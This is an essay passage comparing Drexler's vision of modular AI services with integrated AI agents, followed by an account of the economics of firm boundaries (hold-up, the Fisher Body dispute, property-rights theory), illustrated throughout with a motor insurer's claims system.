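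One of Ngo's objections is that many tasks don't split into separate parts. His example is writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, which required him to keep an overall impression of those ideas in mind. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how services would divide up the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

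The insurer has an easier version of this problem. Its document reader turns photographs of a damaged car into a record with fixed fields, such as the damaged part and the size of the dent. Suppose the photographs also show an unusual paint finish that makes repairs expensive. If the record has no field for paint, the payment calculator never receives that information. A system that learns what to pass between stages could keep it, perhaps in a form that no person could read.

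Ngo accepts that advanced AI may have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it interacts with the others. He thinks that people aren't clever enough to work out the best way to organise thought, so systems that learn their own organisation will outcompete systems that meet this requirement. He points out that if any useful piece of computation counts as a service instead, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and a combination of such services could be as dangerous as any other agent.

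Drexler replies, in section 13 of his report, that unified agents seem simple only because their mechanisms are hidden. An agent that can do the jobs of forty services can be drawn as a single box, but something inside the box still has to choose among its skills and carry information from one to another. Drexler argues that whatever does this inside an agent should work equally well between services. The services could exchange long lists of numbers instead of readable records, and a developer could jointly train services that often work together.

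This answers the claim that only a unified agent can have well-integrated abilities, but it weakens another advantage Drexler sees in services, their visible interfaces. If the document reader passes the payment calculator several thousand numbers that only the calculator can interpret, the insurer can still record them but will have trouble checking them. The insurer would also find it harder to buy a new calculator from someone else, so the two services would in practice have become one system.

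Ngo next objects that services often need the same abilities. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, and if AI services also have a lot in common, it should be cheaper to combine them. Suppose training a system to understand language and everyday facts costs $10 million, and teaching it a particular job costs another $1 million. Training forty services from scratch would cost $440 million, while training one system to do all forty jobs would cost $50 million.

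Developers who adapt copies of one language model to forty separate jobs get the same saving, again for $50 million. Ngo adds that a system would be even more efficient if it could learn new tasks quickly, as people do, without being retrained. He argues that such a system would no longer be a service. On Drexler's later view, it could still be one if each assignment had limits, which leaves open whether customers will want those limits.

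Somebody also has to combine the services for each new kind of task. Ngo argues that an overseer able to do this for any task would need to understand the world broadly and follow complicated plans for as long as they took. After a hailstorm, for example, the insurer's orchestrator might have to predict the number of claims, find garages with spare capacity, and change the fraud checks several times over the following months. Such a system would be hard to limit to a narrow task or a short time, and it could be dangerous if it developed a goal of its own.

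Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of services too. One could predict the claims, another could propose a plan, and a third could look for faults in the plan before a manager decided. In that case, Ngo writes, their real disagreement is about how well a divided overseer could compete with a single one. Each division allows another check but also requires another handover, where information can be lost. The argument alone doesn't establish which effect is larger, and the answer may well differ between a hailstorm and a stock market crash.

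### Powerful services and weak services

Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. An insurer that gives one service the whole job of settling claims avoids most of the handovers but has to trust that service with its money and its customers. If it divides the job among forty services, each is easy to test, but the insurer has to specify and maintain the connections between them.

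The dilemma leaves room for a middle course. An insurer might find that six services are safe enough and cheap enough to connect, just as a moderate number of modules worked best in the earlier example about interface costs. Services would fail only if no size of service were both safe and competitive. Ngo gives reasons to expect the competitive size to grow as AI improves, but doesn't estimate by how much.

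"Powerful" could also refer to a system's skill or to the scope of its task, and Drexler thinks the danger comes mainly from scope. The dilemma is therefore most serious for work in which the two are hard to separate, such as running a company. Ngo expects businesses to hand this kind of work to AI. He argues in *Comments on CAIS* that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. He expects the company to merge its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. But the company could dismiss the executive and still keep the systems separate, so it would need a further reason to merge them, such as inefficient handovers.

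### Services first, integrated systems later

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, expects services to come first and integrated systems to replace them. Hanson quotes this prediction in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Shah reasons that structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. Once developers can build a single integrated system, he expects it to do better at most tasks.

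His main evidence is the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole chain of processing on its final result instead of building and training each stage separately. The insurer could train its document reader to fill in records correctly, and then train its payment calculator on those records. With end-to-end training, it would feed in the photographs, compare the resulting payment with the correct one, and adjust both stages to reduce the error. The document reader would learn to detect the unusual paint even if no one had thought of it. Computer vision and language processing had already moved to end-to-end training by 2019, and Shah thought robotics was starting to do the same.

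Shah also finds some support in human experience. Researchers who work in two fields often bring ideas from one to the other, which suggests that combining different kinds of knowledge is useful. And despite decades of psychological research, people still understand one another much better through intuition than through any explicit theory. Shah suspects that people divide large projects into parts because one brain can't hold the whole project, so a computer with enough capacity might not need to.

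In section 17.4 of his report, Drexler responds to the argument about training. A general system has many tasks, each with its own inputs and measure of success. The path from photographs to payment is one chain, and from an Italian letter to an English translation is another. A developer can train each chain end to end, but this doesn't mean that both should be trained together. Drexler thinks people draw the wrong lesson from existing systems because those systems are narrow enough to form a single chain. Broad ability would require a wide network of chains, and he expects systems that share well-defined skills to be easier to train and more reliable.

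The disagreement then depends on how much learning one task helps with others. Drexler expects few direct links between skills such as organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning, and thinks this reflects the tasks themselves. Shah suspects that it reflects the limits of human minds, but admits that he doesn't know how to argue the point further. A developer could test this by training two networks on different tasks, allowing connections between their inner layers, and checking whether the trained networks use them. Language models have since somewhat supported Shah's view, because one set of weights can handle all three subjects. However, this doesn't show that combining the subjects improves results in each, and direct comparisons between single and multiple agents have had more mixed results.

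Shah's prediction also covers only performance at a particular task when computing power, data and model size are all sufficient. He agrees that a structured system will cope better with situations unlike those in its training, which matters to an insurer facing a new kind of fraud. He also thinks it reasonable to expect integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks and not to search widely for long-term plans. An insurer could therefore replace its four claims services with one end-to-end system, as Shah predicts, and still have a service in Drexler's sense.

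McCluskey proposed self-driving cars as a test of how far machine learning discourages modular design. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, he predicted that a car would contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was broadly right, and fewer if he was wrong. A quick search in 2019 gave no clear answer. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and driving is only one task. If Shah is right, integration should come sooner in some parts of a business than in others. The insurer may have millions of old claims with known payments, enough to train a single system to set payments directly from photographs. It may have only a few hundred lawsuits over refused claims, each with different facts, so it would have more reason to keep separate services for those and have a lawyer check them.

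## Whether cheaper coordination favours markets or larger units

The cost of coordination could lead companies to combine their services or keep them apart, even if one large system performed no better than several small ones. AI can lower transaction costs by comparing vendors, negotiating with them and checking what they deliver. It can also lower coordination costs inside a company by passing on instructions, keeping records and monitoring results. When production costs are equal, the make-or-buy rule depends on which of these two costs is lower, so cheaper coordination favours one side only if one cost falls further than the other.

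Suppose a motor insurer would incur transaction costs of 10 cents a claim if it bought fraud detection from a vendor, and coordination costs of 8 cents if it did the work in-house. It keeps the work in-house. If AI reduces transaction costs to 2 cents and coordination costs to 3 cents, the insurer switches to a vendor. If AI instead reduces coordination costs to 1 cent, the work stays in-house. Transaction costs fall by 80% in both cases, so knowing how far they will fall isn't enough to predict what the insurer will do.

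Equal percentage falls in the two coordination costs can also change the decision. If both fall by 90%, to 1 cent outside and 0.8 cents inside, the amount the insurer saves by coordinating the work itself shrinks from 2 cents to 0.2 cents. A vendor that can screen a claim for half a cent less than the insurer would have lost the contract before and now wins it. As coordination becomes cheap both inside and outside the firm, the choice depends more on who does the work best.

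Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, apply similar reasoning to legal services. Their model adds a fixed yearly cost *F* of maintaining an in-house team. If each piece of work costs *c* in-house and a higher amount *p* outside, a company should do the work itself once it needs at least *F*/(*p* − *c*) pieces a year.

Suppose a legal team costs an insurer $300,000 a year plus $500 for each dispute, while a law firm charges $2,000 a dispute. The insurer needs 200 disputes a year to justify the team. If AI cuts the team's costs to $200,000 a year and $300 a dispute, the threshold falls to 118. But if AI also lets the law firm cut its price to $1,000, the threshold rises to 286, and an insurer with 250 disputes a year would save money by closing its legal team.

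American companies have not clearly moved legal work in-house or out to law firms. Zhang and colleagues report that 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal-services industry in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019. Demand has grown faster at lower-priced law firms than at the largest ones, which suggests that clients are moving work between suppliers, although much of this shift began before generative AI. The change is larger among individuals, who increasingly represent themselves. In federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with a self-represented party reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for almost two decades.

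The employment figures are a weak test, because in-house lawyers who use AI can take on more work without their companies hiring more people. AI also still struggles with long legal tasks. In an October 2026 evaluation, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. The three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes legal-AI benchmarks, but the employment figures don't depend on those benchmarks.

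### Markets run by AI agents

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower transaction costs enough to significantly change what companies make themselves and what they buy. Human negotiators usually want to finish because their time is scarce, but an AI agent can carry on many negotiations at once for months. The insurer's agent could invite bids from fifty fraud-detection vendors, test each product on old claims, and repeat this the next month. Switching this easily would let the insurer capture more of the option value that Baldwin and Clark attribute to modular design.

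Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI buyers to bring markets closer to the textbook ideal of trade with little friction. They also describe agreements that programs could make but people can't. If two programs can read each other's code, each can cooperate only if it sees that the other will do the same. In theory, this allows cooperation even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each side would normally do better by cheating. An insurer and a vendor with such programs would need lawyers less. But reading a neural network's weights doesn't reveal what it will do, so this is far from working for the systems that companies now use.

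Markets also depend on institutions that AI agents mostly lack. Hadfield and Koh point out that people and firms have registered identities, which allow others to sue them, check their credit and look up their past behaviour. Without something similar, a vendor's agent that cheated the insurer could return under another name. It is also unclear who should pay when an agent does something its owner neither intended nor could have foreseen. Until governments or industries settle these matters, an insurer can avoid some of the risk by doing the work in-house.

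Making transactions easier can also create problems. AI already lets job seekers send far more applications, so employers have more to read and more trouble finding the right candidate. The insurer might likewise receive ten thousand bids for one contract. Shahidi and colleagues also recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted. Sellers may respond to AI buyers by making their prices harder to compare.

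It also matters who owns the agent, because one provided by a shopping platform may steer customers towards whatever the platform prefers to sell. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether companies that supply agents will need to build their own underlying models. If they do, the market for agents will probably be as concentrated as the market for models, even while agents make other markets more competitive.

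### The orchestrator in the middle

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make a more detailed case for small units. They expect an hourglass-shaped economy, with at the top an interface that adapts to each user, at the bottom many specialised AI agents competing for work, and between them a thin layer of shared rules that connects the two. The orchestrator would operate in the middle layer.

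A shared protocol, an agreed way of exchanging requests and results, saves work because nobody has to build a custom connection between every pair of services. Forty services would need 780 such connections, and adding another service would mean building 40 more. If all forty follow the protocol, they need only 40 connections, and each new service adds one.

Somebody still has to check the results. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, checking a task that involves *k* services costs

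*bk*^γ + *dqk*².

The first term is the cost of checking each service separately. γ is assumed to be less than 1 because a company can reuse its tests, so doubling the number of services less than doubles this cost. The second term is the cost of checking that the services agree with one another. It grows with the square of *k* because the number of pairs does, and *q* can be read as the chance that a task needs such checks. Suppose *b* and *d* are both 1 and γ is 0.5. If *q* is zero, checking costs 2 for a task with four services and 4 for a task with sixteen. If *q* is 0.1, the costs are 3.6 and 29.6.

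Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect separate services to succeed where mistakes are easy to undo, as in research or drafting, and to fail in payment ledgers and safety-critical control systems. The insurer could change its weather checker every month, but its payment calculator and its accounts have to agree to the cent. Klein and Wieczorek also say that the hourglass becomes unstable if *q* rises in proportion to the number of services on the market. This can't be quite right, because *q* can't exceed 1. The formula instead suggests that even a small, constant *q* becomes expensive when each task involves many services.

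They acknowledge that AI will also help large firms. In the economist Oliver Williamson's 1967 model, each layer of management passes on only part of what top managers intend. If each layer preserves 90%, five layers preserve 59%. If AI reporting raises each layer's figure to 98%, five layers preserve 90%, and a much larger firm becomes manageable.

Klein and Wieczorek still expect specialists to win wherever knowledge changes quickly. A vendor can spread the cost of keeping a fraud detector up to date over a hundred clients, while an insurer with its own detector pays the full cost. They predict smaller firms in fields such as law, medicine and software, and larger ones in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing. The figures on lawyers fit this prediction only loosely, since companies have neither brought legal work in-house nor outsourced more of it. Spreading costs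 can also favour size, because the developer of a general model has more customers than any specialist.

The prediction depends on γ being below 1, which Klein and Wieczorek assume without deriving or measuring it. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of market. They expect centralisation to return if the orchestrator's owner gains control of identity, reputation, prices and the choice of supplier. Interfaces that change with every task might confuse people, which would make coordination expensive again. Mistakes will remain costly even if computation becomes almost free, because the damage from a wrong payment depends on the amount paid. Customers may then pay firms mainly to accept responsibility. Klein and Wieczorek worry most about one company both controlling the orchestrator and accepting the liability, since that would recreate the integrated firm.

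*Going Headless?* argues that open protocols won't prevent this. Suppose the insurer's orchestrator sends photographs to an outside damage estimator. The company that runs the orchestrator can see how often customers use the estimator, where it fails and which estimates they accept. It can then build its own estimator or send the photographs to a favoured rival, and no contract stops it. Suppliers are safer when customers pay for accountability, such as an accountant's signature or records that will satisfy a regulator.

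Cheaper transactions could therefore keep ownership spread among thousands of owners while a handful of systems decide what most of the services do. Klein and Wieczorek themselves predict a few enormous orchestrators and a great many tiny suppliers.

### Copies that share the same aims

Much of the cost of running a large company comes from people wanting different things. The head of the insurer's fraud team might exaggerate the amount of fraud to protect the team's budget, so the insurer pays auditors to check. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could remove most of these costs. If all the workers were copies of one AI that faithfully served the chief executive, they could trust the information they got from one another. Companies stop growing when the costs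 of conflict outweigh the advantages of size, so without the conflict they could become much larger. Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, noting that the modules of an AI need not have preferences of their own.

Wei Dai suggests that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI. Other countries would then have to do the same or fall behind. But Wei Dai recalls that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and treats this as a warning about using theory to predict the future.

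Shah raised two objections in the comments on the post. The first was that honest workers still have to communicate. In the large companies where Shah had worked, the main difficulty was that the plan was too large and complex to understand easily, and copies of an AI might have the same trouble. The second was that the argument doesn't seem to apply to Drexler's services, since developers optimise each service for a different task and the services' aims may conflict. Wei Dai agreed that the argument doesn't apply to services, but saw this as another reason to expect AGI to outcompete them.

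That conclusion depends on how expensive the conflicts between services are. A fraud detector trained to catch as much fraud as possible may flag too many honest customers. But the insurer can raise the score at which it investigates a claim, which is much easier than changing what a department head wants. Two copies of one model, despite having the same weights, could work against each other if the insurer told one to minimise payments and the other to keep customers happy. The saving comes from the common aim, and the argument assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the aim they intend.

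Borrowing an idea from Hanson, Wei Dai suggested that a merged company could deal with the problem of communication by running each division as if it were a separate firm, with head office stepping in only on the rare occasions when coordination is worthwhile. Shah thought the company might lose the benefit of seeing which firms succeed and which fail, but Wei Dai replied that it could keep separate accounts for each division. Shah came to think that conflicts of interest are probably a bigger problem than communication, while Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure. A company organised this way would have one owner, but its AI services might be nearly as separate as before.

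The two also disagreed about competition law. Shah expected it to stop companies from becoming so large, while Wei Dai thought it might not apply when monopolies in different industries merge. Neither claimed to know the law well.

### The gain from removing a double markup

One of the gains described in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* would arise even without AI. Before two monopolies merge, each adds its own markup, and together the markups are so high that they reduce the companies' combined profit. After the merger, they can charge each other only what an extra unit costs to produce.

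Suppose one company has the only model that can estimate damage from photographs, and another sells the only claims system that uses it. Each system needs one licence for the model, and neither company has any costs. If the price of a system is *P*, the number sold is *Q*, where

*P* = 100 − *Q*.

The model's owner charges *w* for each licence. The seller of the claims system then chooses *Q* to maximise its profit, (100 − *Q* − *w*)*Q*, which gives *Q* = (100 − *w*)/2. Knowing this, the model's owner sets *w* = 50, which maximises *w*(100 − *w*)/2. The seller therefore sells 25 systems at a price of 75. The model's owner earns 50 × 25 = 1,250 and the seller earns (75 − 50) × 25 = 625, for a total of 1,875.

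If the companies merge, they choose *Q* to maximise (100 − *Q*)*Q*. They sell 50 systems at a price of 50 and earn 2,500. Their joint profit rises by a third, and customers pay less.

The gain from merging depends on both companies having market power. If several developers offered equally good models, competition would push the licence fee towards zero, and a merger would add nothing. The companies could get the same result by contract if the model's owner charged a single fee of 1,600 and nothing for each licence. The seller would then sell 50 systems and keep 900, so both companies would do better than before. If AI makes such contracts cheaper to negotiate and enforce, it removes one of the reasons to merge. Companies that merge for this reason need only a common owner.

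### Automated firms and the limits on their size

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a more thorough kind of integration in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines AI copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers. A central version would send out specialised copies and absorb what each learned. The copies would communicate through the numbers inside their networks, with almost no misunderstanding. The company would have central direction and a continuing form of joint training, although most of its parts would still be specialists.

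Patel expects cheaper coordination to make firms much larger, but doesn't think that one firm will inevitably take over the economy. Following Branwen, Patel argues that a company's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A firm that bought everything from itself could drift far from what customers want before it noticed. The conflict of interest between shareholders and management would also get worse, because the AI in charge would know vastly more about the company than its shareholders did. Patel gives this forecast as a whole only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

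Hadfield and Koh expect AI to make markets work better, but they also give reasons to expect larger firms. They think the limits on firms' growth come mostly from human nature, since people communicate slowly and would often rather not work. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. In the model, as unrelated abilities become cheaper to maintain within one firm, and as different markets start to need the same abilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones. If real economies behave this way, AI services staying separate for a long time would be weak evidence that they will remain separate.

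### Whether AI systems would need to trade

A more radical argument is that economics is the wrong guide, because advanced AI systems would have no reason to stay separate. People trade partly because they can't copy one another's skills. A lawyer needs years to become a doctor and can't do both jobs at once. An AI system that learned contract law could give other systems the weights that contain the skill. On this view, one large model would absorb the abilities of all the others, and its parts would have no need to trade with one another. The same few general models now lead at most tasks, rather than a different specialist at each, which supports this view.

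However, a model with general ability still needs information specific to each job. To handle a disputed insurance claim, it needs the policy, the correspondence and the insurer's past decisions, and for the next claim it needs a different set. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Training it on everything its copies have learned could help, but may damage older skills. Even a very general model may therefore work as many separate instances, each with its own information.

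How much this matters depends on how much a job requires beyond general skill. Most people become competent in a new job within about three years. Much of what they learn is common to the whole profession, so a general model would already know it, and the rest might fit into a summary. But the insurer's rivals won't share their confidential files, and new claims arrive every day, so any summary would be incomplete.

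A skill copied from one AI system may not work in another. Programmers can copy open-source software in seconds, but they may spend weeks making it work with their own and checking it for malicious code. An AI system that accepted weights from another developer would face the same problem, and the weights would be harder to inspect. Transfers should be easiest between copies of one model with one owner, so copying may unify services within each company much sooner than across companies.

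### Specialised parts and a self-sufficient whole

The history of communication gives each side some support. Telephones and computers made it easier to buy from outsiders, but many firms grew because the same inventions made them easier to manage. Companies still hire employees for work that is hard to specify, as Coase would expect, so the insurer might buy a document reader but decide in-house how to respond to a new kind of fraud.

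Specialisation and unification might also happen together, at different levels. As an animal's cells came to depend on one another, they lost the ability to live alone, and a liver cell now relies on the rest of the animal to find food. If AI systems could exchange information quickly enough, each might similarly lose abilities that others could supply, while the group became better able to maintain itself. The insurer's letter writer might be unable to read a claim or plan a week's work, but the system around it could still detect that a supplier had failed and commission a replacement. Drexler's prediction of specialised services would then be correct, but the narrowness of each service would be a poor guide to what they could do together.

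AI services could integrate under one owner or many. If transactions became nearly free, separate companies could coordinate almost as closely as the departments of one firm, though whether such an economy would count as an agent is a separate question. The idea is speculative, and it assumes that AI systems will exchange far more than text. It may also be worth keeping some differences between the services. If every insurer relied on the same fraud detector, a criminal who learned to fool it could cheat them all, so each insurer would have a reason to use a different one.

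## Hold-up, ownership and the incentive to invest

Companies may merge to reduce the costs of coordinating while they work together, but also because of what one of them has to invest beforehand. An investment is relationship-specific if it is worth much less once the relationship with one partner ends. After a company has made such an investment, its partner can use this dependence to demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. A company that expects hold-up may not invest at all. Putting both companies under one owner removes the threat, but it can also discourage people whose effort the new owner needs.

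### How hold-up prevents investment

Suppose a developer could spend 60 to adapt its fraud detector to one company's AI model, and the two products would then earn 100 together, for a net gain of 40. The developer can't recover the 60 once it's spent, and the adaptation is useless with any other model, so the model's owner can wait until the work is finished and then ask for a larger share. If neither side can earn anything from the adaptation without the other, and they split the 100 evenly, the developer gets 50 and loses 10 overall, so a developer that foresees this won't start the work.

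Williamson called this change in the developer's position the "fundamental transformation". In UBS's profile *Oliver Williamson*, the economist Oliver Hart explains the idea with a coal mine. At first there is competition, because many power companies could build a plant next to the mine. Once one company has built there, it and the mine's owner have to bargain with each other.

The developer could ask for a contract that guarantees it 70, but real contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't cover every circumstance. The model's owner could honour the guarantee for a year, then retire the model version the detector needs and ask for money to keep it running. Williamson defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, replies that hold-up can happen without deceit, whenever events fall outside the contract and one side gains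 more by exploiting them than it loses in reputation.

Reputation partly protects the developer. A model's owner that promises 70 but pays 50 gains 20 once. If other developers hear about it and stop adapting their services, the owner loses the 30 it would have kept from each later deal. The two companies could also share the cost at the start. If the model's owner pays 30 of the 60, the developer spends only 30 and later receives 50. But the owner then has to check that the developer spent the money on the adaptation.

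A merger avoids these difficulties. One company that owned both the detector and the model would spend 60, earn 100 and keep the difference. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) argues that contracts become more expensive to write and enforce as investments become more specific, because each side has more to gain by exploiting the other. The paper assumes that the cost of managing an asset inside the firm doesn't rise in the same way. If so, companies should merge when their investments are highly specific and use contracts when they are not.

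### Second suppliers and common standards

A second model can also protect the developer. Suppose the adapted detector would be worth 40 with a rival's model. If the developer receives what it could earn elsewhere plus half of what remains, its payment is

40 + (100 − 40)/2 = 70.

The developer now makes a profit of 10, so it does the work, although it never uses the second model. With a fallback worth *v*, the developer receives 50 + *v*/2, so the investment is worthwhile if *v* is above 20.

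This result depends on how the two sides bargain. In some theories, a fallback matters only if it is better than what the developer would have received anyway. A fallback of 40 would then leave the payment at 50, and the second model would protect the developer only if the work were worth more than 60 there.

Klein and his co-authors illustrate the same point with a printing press that a publisher rents for $5,500 a day. The press costs its owner $1,500 a day to run and would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere. The publisher could therefore push the rent down by almost $3,000 before the owner would do better by moving it. If a second publisher nearby is willing to pay $3,500, the first can't push the rent down by more than $2,000.

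Klein and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why newspaper publishers generally owned their presses in the 1970s and book publishers generally did not. A newspaper has to come out on time, so a printer who threatened to stop work could do it serious damage. A book publisher plans further ahead and can use presses anywhere in the country. They thought hold-up couldn't explain why Ford had bought a company that made spark plugs, because manufacturers could easily standardise spark plugs across different cars.

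A common standard for AI services would help in the same way. If models from several companies accepted the same claims record and returned the same kinds of answer, the developer could reuse much of the work that cost it 60. To gain much protection, the developer would need both a standard that made switching cheaper than starting again and a second model good enough for the job. Where both exist, companies can often get the protection of a merger while remaining separate. Highly specific investments are therefore a weaker reason to expect integration than they first appear, because customers and suppliers can choose to make them less specific.

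### The dispute over Fisher Body

The standard example of hold-up shows how hard it is to establish why two companies merged. In 1919, General Motors agreed to buy almost all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. According to Klein and his co-authors, demand then grew much faster than either company had expected. General Motors thought the price had become too high, and Fisher Body refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors found the relationship intolerable and merged with Fisher Body in 1926. Economists repeated this account in textbooks and articles for two decades.

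In April 2000, three papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics* rejected the hold-up explanation of General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body. In one of them, *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) found no evidence of a hold-up. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher Body since 1919 and bought only the other 40% in 1926. Between 1922 and 1925, Fisher Body built eight body plants, all near General Motors plants, and the companies disagreed mainly about who should pay for them. By 1924, three of the Fisher brothers sat on General Motors' board, which made it unlikely that they were deliberately running up its costs.

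*The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) describes the relationship before the merger as one of trust. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) argues that General Motors bought the rest of Fisher Body mainly because it feared losing the Fisher brothers and because new plants were hard to finance. It finds that the brothers did hold up General Motors, but only after they had become its employees. The merger had given General Motors the factories, but the brothers could still take their skills elsewhere. *The holdup game* (2020) records that when they threatened to leave together in 1934, William du Pont called it "almost a hold up".

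Klein later accepted that Fisher Body had built its new plants in the right places and that General Motors owned the specialised tools and dies, but he still believes a hold-up took place. In his revised account, Fisher Body resisted building the plants in 1922 until General Motors agreed to provide half the capital. The price formula still included a profit meant to reward Fisher Body for providing all the capital, so General Motors overpaid. Klein argues that two well-informed companies will usually settle a hold-up without leaving factories in the wrong places. If he is right, hold-up is harder to detect, because a transfer of money can look like ordinary bargaining.

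If the owner of an AI model buys a company that builds services on it, the buyer may want to avoid hold-up, hire the engineers or keep the product from a rival, and outsiders will rarely know which motive mattered most. Comparisons of many transactions are better evidence than a single case. Klein quotes the economist Michael Whinston, who called the evidence that specific investments make integration more likely "one of the great success stories" of the field. But the tendency has many exceptions. For example, A. O. Smith made car frames with equipment designed largely for General Motors, its main customer, and Coase found that the two companies had worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

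### Why a merger can weaken incentives

Hold-up theory explains why depending on another company can be risky, but it doesn't explain why people would behave better after a merger. Hart makes this criticism of Williamson in *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*. According to Freeland, Williamson answers that courts hear disputes between companies but mostly stay out of disputes within one, so managers make the final decision in those. But the owner of the fraud detector, who wanted a larger share before the merger, may still want one after becoming an employee.

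Grossman and Hart (1986) add a puzzle in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. Suppose a company buys its supplier, leaves the old owner in charge with all the supplier's profits, and pays the same price for the supplier's work. This copies the old arrangement. If the buyer could also intervene whenever that would help, merging would never be worse than staying separate, and nothing would limit the size of firms.

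Their solution depends on defining ownership as the right to decide whatever an incomplete contract leaves open. If a publisher has ordered a fixed number of books and then wants more, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print them. A company that buys its supplier can't credibly promise to intervene only when this helps both sides, because the promise would have to cover decisions that nobody could describe in advance. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the theory to employees. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while an outside customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm.

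In this theory, called the property-rights theory of the firm, the two sides bargain their way to a sensible decision whoever the owner is. Ownership affects how they divide the gains, and therefore what they are willing to invest beforehand. The owner has more to fall back on if bargaining fails, so the owner keeps more of the benefit of investing and the other side keeps less.

Suppose the developer of the fraud detector can make an extra effort that costs it 12 and raises joint earnings by 20. If the developer owns the detector, the effort also adds 10 to what it could earn with another model. It gains half of each increase, or 15 in total, so it makes the effort. If the model's owner has bought the detector, the developer has nothing to take elsewhere and would gain only 10, so it doesn't make the effort.

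The model's owner can make an improvement of its own, which costs 25 and raises joint earnings by 40. If it owns the detector, the improvement also adds 20 to what it could earn without the developer. It therefore gains 30 from the improvement if it owns the detector, but only 20 otherwise. Selling the detector to the model's owner secures the improvement, worth a net 15, but loses the developer's effort, worth a net 8, so the sale is worthwhile. If the developer's effort had been worth more than the improvement, the companies would have done better to stay separate.

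The earlier merger had no such drawback because the new owner could order someone to spend the 60. Ownership matters most for investments that nobody can order or verify, such as the thought an engineer puts into a difficult case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written when Hart shared the Nobel prize, gives the example of an invention that requires a machine and a distribution channel. If innovation is the hardest part to put into a contract, the inventor may be the best owner of both, even with little experience of production or distribution.

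Grossman and Hart tested the idea on the insurance industry, where either the insurer or the sales agent may own the list of clients. An agent who owns the list can move clients to another insurer if the first one raises its prices or neglects them. This gives the agent a reason to find lasting clients and serve them well, but gives the insurer less reason to spend money attracting new ones. The theory predicts that agents will own the list when renewals depend heavily on their work. In the United States at the time, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance, which customers renew often, and about 12% for life insurance, which they often keep for decades. The figures fit the theory, although the two kinds of insurance differ in other ways.

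Hart concludes in *Incomplete Contracts* that, as a general rule, merging two firms adds value if their assets are highly complementary and reduces it if the assets are independent. Applying this rule to two AI services would mean asking how much either could earn without the other. The rule has exceptions. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) note in *Theory of firm scope* that taking assets away from someone can occasionally improve that person's incentives, for example by discouraging effort that only strengthens a bargaining position.

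### Headquarters and two managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the property-rights theory to ask whether AI will centralise economic decisions. They start from a 1945 essay in which the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge that people have about their own circumstances. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. In one example, headquarters runs a chain of cafés and each manager runs one café.

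The three parties first agree whether headquarters will own both cafés (central ownership) or each manager will own one (local ownership). Each party then makes investments that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something and divide the proceeds.

They divide the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what its arrival adds to the total across the six orders in which the three could arrive. The model assumes that the managers can't work together without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters can only work alone. This happens in three of the orders. In one order, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the remaining two, the manager arrives last and completes the group.

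Now suppose a manager invests slightly more. Let *G* be what this adds when all three cooperate, *P* what it adds when the manager and headquarters have only that manager's café, and *S* what it adds when the manager works alone in a café that the manager owns. Under local ownership, the manager's reward for the extra investment is

*G*/3 + *P*/6 + *S*/2.

Local autonomy, α, is the share of *P* that the manager can achieve without headquarters, so *S* = α*P*, with α between 0 and 1. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how much it multiplies the value of an investment to have the same people control both cafés instead of one, and it is at least 1.

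Under central ownership, a manager without headquarters has no café and earns nothing, so the last term disappears. But headquarters and one manager now have both cafés at their disposal, which multiplies the middle term by λ. The manager's reward becomes

*G*/3 + λ*P*/6.

The first term is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives the manager a stronger incentive when

λ*P*/6 > *P*/6 + α*P*/2,

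which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

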